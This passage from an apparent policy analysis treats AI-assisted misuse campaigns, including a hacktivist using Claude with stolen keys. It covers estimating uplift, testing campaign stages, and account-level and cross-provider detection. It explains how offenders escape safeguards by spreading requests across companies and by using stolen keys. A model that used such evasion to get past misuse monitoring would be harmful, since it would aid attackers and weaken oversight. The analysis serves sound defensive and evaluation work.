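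The break-ins need a separate estimate. If the hacktivist could have entered ten of the 14 organisations without AI, AI added four. If they would never have started without it, AI added all 14, and there is no meaningful ratio to report. Claude's contribution could be smaller than AI's total contribution, because the hacktivist also used other models, at least to produce findings that agents then checked.

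The most useful missing fact for this estimate is whether the person could already build complex software. Police could learn this from the person's devices or employment history. If investigators found old projects of similar difficulty, the chance that the person could have built the service alone might rise to 80%, and the range would narrow to 24–72%. If they found several failed attempts and put the chance at 20%, the range would narrow to 6–18%. Evidence that people used the service to harass someone would change the estimate of harm but not necessarily the estimate of uplift.

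Domain thresholds would give little warning of a campaign like this. OpenAI lists "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations" among the examples for its lowest cyber level. Exposing people's political views is not obviously a mass-casualty event or a billion-dollar loss. It fits better under systemic risk, which METR's sample framework defines to include large-scale harm to fundamental rights.

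### Are there too many combinations to test?

A campaign with five stages, each carried out with or without AI, has 32 possible combinations, and one with ten stages has 1,024. Adding different actors, models and types of victim makes the total unmanageable. This would be a decisive objection to assessing whole campaigns if assessors had to test every combination.

Evaluators can test each stage once and then check only the links between neighbouring stages. Five stages require five tests and four link checks, or nine in all, and ten stages require 19. If multiplying the results for two stages correctly predicts the result for the pair, there is less reason to test larger groups that contain that pair.

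Different campaigns also share stages. Extortionists, spies and recruiters all need to find the important parts of a large collection of private data, so one good test of that skill would serve several assessments. Assessors can choose campaigns using real cases and expert judgement, as Murray and colleagues did when they cut 560 cyber scenarios to nine. Assessors can also leave out combinations in which AI has no effect on a nearly impossible bottleneck, and return to them if that changes.

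This shortcut would miss some effects between distant stages, such as a careless early search that puts defenders on alert for a later theft. A few complete runs, like those on AISI's cyber ranges, could catch them.

It would also miss campaigns that nobody has thought of. The Code's requirement for open-ended testing helps, because evaluators must look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties" and not just work through a list. Developers will still have to learn about some combinations from offenders, so monitoring after release is part of the assessment.

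### When no provider sees the whole campaign

Most automated safeguards judge a single request or conversation. Account-level review looks at everything an account has done over days or months, which can reveal a campaign made of requests that look harmless separately. For instance, the Moscow procurement manager's polite emails to suppliers looked suspicious only when read alongside the internal briefings.

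Weak signals of misuse can compound, just as small amounts of help can. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to someone running a campaign, and each of five kinds of request is five times as common among those accounts as among others. An account that makes one kind of request has about a 0.05% chance of belonging to someone running a campaign. If the signals are independent, an account that makes all five has a 24% chance, which is enough to justify a closer look.

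If the offender made three kinds of request to one company and two to another, the first company would put the chance at about 1.2% and the second at 0.25%, so probably neither would investigate. They could reach 24% only by combining their evidence.

Real signals are less independent than this. A security consultant may also survey networks, write attack code and sort sensitive files, so a reviewer who treated these as separate grounds for suspicion would accuse many innocent people. Reviewers also need signs of purpose, such as a ransom note or an instruction to hide who is buying the goods.

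Account-level review also relies on each account belonging to one person. GTG-50029 used stolen keys, so its activity appeared under the names of the keys' owners. Reviewing each account separately would have mixed the hacktivist's requests with legitimate ones and split the campaign across several victims' accounts. Investigators then have to link the activity through evidence such as shared servers, distinctive tools or repeated instructions.

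Companies can share those traces without exchanging whole conversations. Anthropic published the network addresses and websites connected with GTG-50029, and says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Outside information can also start an investigation. Anthropic found the radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes On Wagner, whose reporting independently confirmed who was involved.

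The formal frameworks do less to encourage this kind of sharing. Google DeepMind aims to tell governments when a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Because that warning is about a single model, a campaign that combines moderate help from several models might never trigger it, even if each company has seen part of the campaign.

Sharing would also improve estimates of uplift. An AI provider knows what the offender asked for, while a victim, bank or website host may know what worked and where the campaign stalled. With both kinds of record, an assessor could often identify the bottleneck, and might find similar attacks the same person carried out before using AI.

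Linking accounts across companies reduces privacy because it means keeping more data about more people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. A mistaken label on one service could also be applied to the same person on another. Companies could limit these risks by sharing technical traces first and requesting account details only when the traces match.
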